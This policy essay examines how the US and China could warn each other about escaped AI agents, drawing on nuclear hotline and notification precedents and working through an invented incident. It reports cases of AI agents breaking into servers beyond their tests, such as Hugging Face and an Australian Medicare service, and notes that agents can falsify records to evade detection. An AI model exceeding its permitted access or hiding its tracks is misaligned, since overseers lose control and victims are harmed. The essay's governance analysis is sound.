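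The country where the accident happens judges whether the release is serious enough to require notification. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. Wind calculations pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no country sent a notification. The stations could detect the release because a radioactive cloud drifts across borders and carries a recognisable mixture of elements. Even that much detection would be hard with AI, because an agent can route its work through rented servers in several countries and falsify its records.

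### Who answers, and how they know the message is real

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The line that opened between Washington and Moscow in August 1963 linked a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had taken nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The governments chose text because an interpreter can easily make mistakes on a live call, and because text gives leaders time to think before they answer. AI adds another reason to use text, since a program can now imitate a president's voice.

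Each side's embassy also gave the other side paper tapes holding the code for its messages. Officials today could hand over cryptographic keys in person in the same way and replace them regularly. A signature made with such a key would prove which office sent a message, but not that the message was true. The two offices would also need a second route, perhaps through their embassies, in case the agents they were discussing had broken into the first.

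Staffing is the weaker part of the current plan. Trade negotiators handle most of the coordination on AI for both sides, according to a Reuters report cited by researchers at Fudan University. The researchers think this makes sense because the trade teams meet often and have fairly stable contacts. But trade negotiators don't work night shifts, and they may stop talking during a tariff dispute. The current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027 unless the two governments extend it as promised.

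The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres are a better model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open one in each capital, and the American centre, in the State Department, is staffed day and night. The centres mostly pass on routine notices of events such as missile tests and movements of weapons. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use them for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election, but the message did not settle the dispute over who was responsible. Besides round-the-clock staff, an AI office would also need an engineer who can read a server log and somebody with the authority to wake a minister.

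The governments would also have to agree on how soon to reply. A person, not a machine, could confirm receipt within 15 minutes, and a technical answer could follow within two hours, even if only to say that investigators have found nothing yet. A system that doubles its chip use every six hours would be using four times as many chips after a 12-hour delay.

### What to put in a warning and what to leave out

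The Early Notification Convention lists what a country must report, including the time, place and nature of the accident, its known or assumed cause, and how it will probably develop. Only some of this is available in the first hour. A first message about escaped agents could give the network addresses they have used, what they have been seen doing, what the developer has already stopped, what the other country should block, and when to expect an update.

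That is enough for the recipient to act, and it leaves out the model's name, weights and abilities, and how the sender noticed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, likewise suggested that cooperation might start with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder it.

Information about software flaws is harder to share. If the agents got in through an unknown flaw, the country being warned needs to know about it to keep them out, but could also use it for spying. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and American officials assume that Chinese intelligence agencies see the reports. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use. A compromise would be to warn the software's maker first and tell the other government only which product to disconnect, though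 even that would give a skilled hacker a good idea of where to look.

A government may also fear that a warning will be taken as an admission of fault. The two sides could agree in advance that a warning admits no fault and that neither will use it in court. Staying silent may also carry legal risk. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without deciding who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. Governments disagree about whether the same duty applies to computer networks, but a state that knew about escaped agents and said nothing could be accused of breaching it.

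A country's warning would be more believable if it included something an attacker would not want to give away. A spy agency could easily claim that its attack was an accident. But a government that was really attacking would be reluctant to send a complete list of the addresses its AI agents control, because the other side could use the list to shut them all down.

### Why routine use matters more than the line

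On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, even though the two defence ministries had had a dedicated telephone link since 2008. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing tends to treat such calls as a sign of good relations, so it tends to refuse them when relations are bad, even though they are most useful then.

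*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The nuclear precedents support this. Operators tested the 1963 Washington-Moscow hotline every hour, sometimes with passages from literature, so that in a crisis they would already know that it worked and who was at the other end. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading towards the area only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was entering the war.

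The risk reduction centres had even more practice. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, almost six a day. These notices were routine, and officials didn't have to decide whether sending one would look weak.

Naval cooperation also continued when political relations worsened. American and Soviet warships used to harass each other by aiming guns or steering too close. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 banned such behaviour, gave captains signals for explaining what they were doing, and had naval officers from both sides review incidents together each year. Dangerous encounters became much rarer, and the reviews continued through the invasion of Afghanistan and most of the other quarrels of the period. The agreement could not prevent deliberate collisions,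 and in 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. But naval officers on both sides had good reason to keep it, because their own crews were in danger. AI engineers in the two countries have no comparable experience of protecting each other.

This example uses invented probabilities to illustrate what routine adds. Suppose Chinese officials find American AI agents on a Chinese server and think there is a 30% chance the intrusion is deliberate.

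| How the channel is normally used | Chance of a prompt warning if it is an accident | Chance of a prompt warning if it is an attack | Chance of an attack after a warning | Chance of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 10% | 5% | 18% | 31% |
| Routinely | 80% | 20% | 10% | 63% |

Officials can infer almost nothing from silence on a channel that is rarely used. Once warnings are routine, receiving one is more reassuring, but silence becomes alarming. That alarm is useful if the other government is hiding an incident, but dangerous if it hasn't noticed one. In July 2026 OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and the channel had been in regular use, Chinese officials might have spent those nine days growing more certain that their country was under attack.

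The channel should therefore also carry questions. If the victim had been Chinese, its government could have sent Washington the server name that Hugging Face found in its records in mid-July and asked whose it was. OpenAI would then have had a reason to look days before it did. Bessent's description covers only warnings from the side whose model is responsible, so the two governments would have to add questions.

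The same two governments have already let similar arrangements lapse. Obama and Xi agreed on a hotline for cybercrime cases in 2015, and the talks attached to it stopped after 2017. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks and did not hold a second round. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two governments have not settled which incidents call for a warning or how to react to one, so either could mistake a technical fault for an attack. Practice with minor notices would help them settle both questions, because officials could argue about each case while little was at stake.

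### A case with a Chinese developer

An escaped system could as easily be Chinese as American, though most discussion assumes it will be American. In this invented case, Elm is a developer in Hangzhou and Fir is a cloud company in Ohio. At 10 a.m. on a Saturday in Hangzhou (9 p.m. on Friday in Ohio), Elm's engineers discover that agents from a test have been running on Fir's servers for six hours. They stop the test and call their regulator.

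| Hours since discovery | What Beijing must know | What Washington must know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which of Fir's addresses the agents reached, and whether Elm can still control them | That the warning is genuine, and that Fir is the company to call |
| 3 | Whether any Chinese government body was using the model | Whether the agents are still active, and whose data is on those servers |
| 6 | Whether Fir has cut the agents off, and whether it has found copies that Elm cannot see | Whether Fir's logs match Elm's records |
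| 12 | Whether Washington is planning a response | Whether anyone else got in the same way |
| 24 | Which other countries' servers the agents used | Which other countries' servers the agents used |

Beijing may find the three-hour entry the hardest. If an intelligence agency was testing the model, the officials on the line may not know, or may have orders not to say. Washington would be suspicious anyway, because American agencies have for years accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American power, water and telephone networks. American officials might therefore start by assuming a 70% chance of an attack instead of 30%. With the figures for a routine channel, a warning would lower that only to 37%.

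Matching the logs could lower it further. Suppose Elm hands over a list of 500 commands its agents ran on Fir's machines. Elm's account becomes much more believable if Fir finds exactly those 500. If Fir finds 540, the other 40 could come from a fault in Elm's records, a copy Elm has lost, or a spy who followed the agents in. Engineers from both companies would have to compare details to find out which, and neither government has said it would let them talk directly. Fir may also host an American military contractor and refuse to confirm anything about the contractor's machines.

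By hour 12 the danger may come from the response. If American military hackers break into Elm's network to shut down the agents, Beijing will see an intrusion by a foreign state, this time a deliberate one. Washington could announce the operation first, as Johnson did with the aircraft, but that would give anyone hiding at Elm time to prepare. It would often be safer to ask Beijing to switch the machines off by a deadline, after which Washington would act itself. On the same visit that produced the AI channel, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The officials running the AI channel and the military line would need to know what each had sent, or Beijing could receive a reassurance on one and nothing on the other.

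### What other countries would hear

The US-China agreement creates no obligations to third countries. If Elm's agents had travelled through a data centre in Malaysia, the Malaysian government would have had to rely on someone choosing to tell it.

| Country | What it needs to know | Who would probably tell it today |
|---|---|---|
| One that hosts a data centre where copies are running | Which building and which customer | The cloud provider, if the provider has noticed |
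| One whose own systems the agents entered | What they reached, and whether they have gone | The developer, or its own security agency |
| A member of the European Union | Whether the model is on sale there, and what went wrong | The European AI Office, if the developer reports to it |
| One that is not yet affected | Signs to look for and software to fix | Software makers and the news |

Australia is a real example of a country in the second row. EconoTimes reports that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a close American ally, but no treaty entitled it to a warning from Washington.

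Host countries have the strongest claim to early notice, because they may be the only ones who can legally order a data centre on their territory to shut down. They also have the least information. An American company may own a data centre in Malaysia and a Chinese company may rent it, and Malaysian officials would have to order a shutdown on the word of a foreign government that won't share its evidence. Host governments could instead require operators, as a condition of the data centre's licence, to notify them within an hour of isolating machines over an AI incident. They would then get notice even if the American and Chinese governments were not speaking to each other.

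Under the nuclear convention, a country that has an accident can notify the IAEA once, and the agency passes the notice to countries not yet affected through contacts that each member must keep available at all times. No agency does this for AI. The closest equivalent is a United Nations directory, opened in May 2024, in which more than 100 states have named contacts for serious cyber incidents. The UN periodically tests whether these contacts respond to messages. Governments could add AI incidents to the directory without creating a new organisation. China, which wants the UN to have the central role, would probably approve. Kratsios might object, although a shared contact list falls far short of global governance.

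However, a notice to 100 governments would soon leak, and criminals could learn of a flaw before the victims had fixed it. The United States and China might also prefer to settle an embarrassing accident privately. The two governments could tell the host country at once, other affected countries the same day, and everyone else once a repair was available. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl while children in neighbouring countries were drinking contaminated milk, so the country at fault should not decide alone whether to delay a warning.

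Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They could name the two offices, exchange keys and order a daily test message from January 2027 without a treaty. Host countries could use the UN dialogue in New York in May to raise their own claim to be warned.
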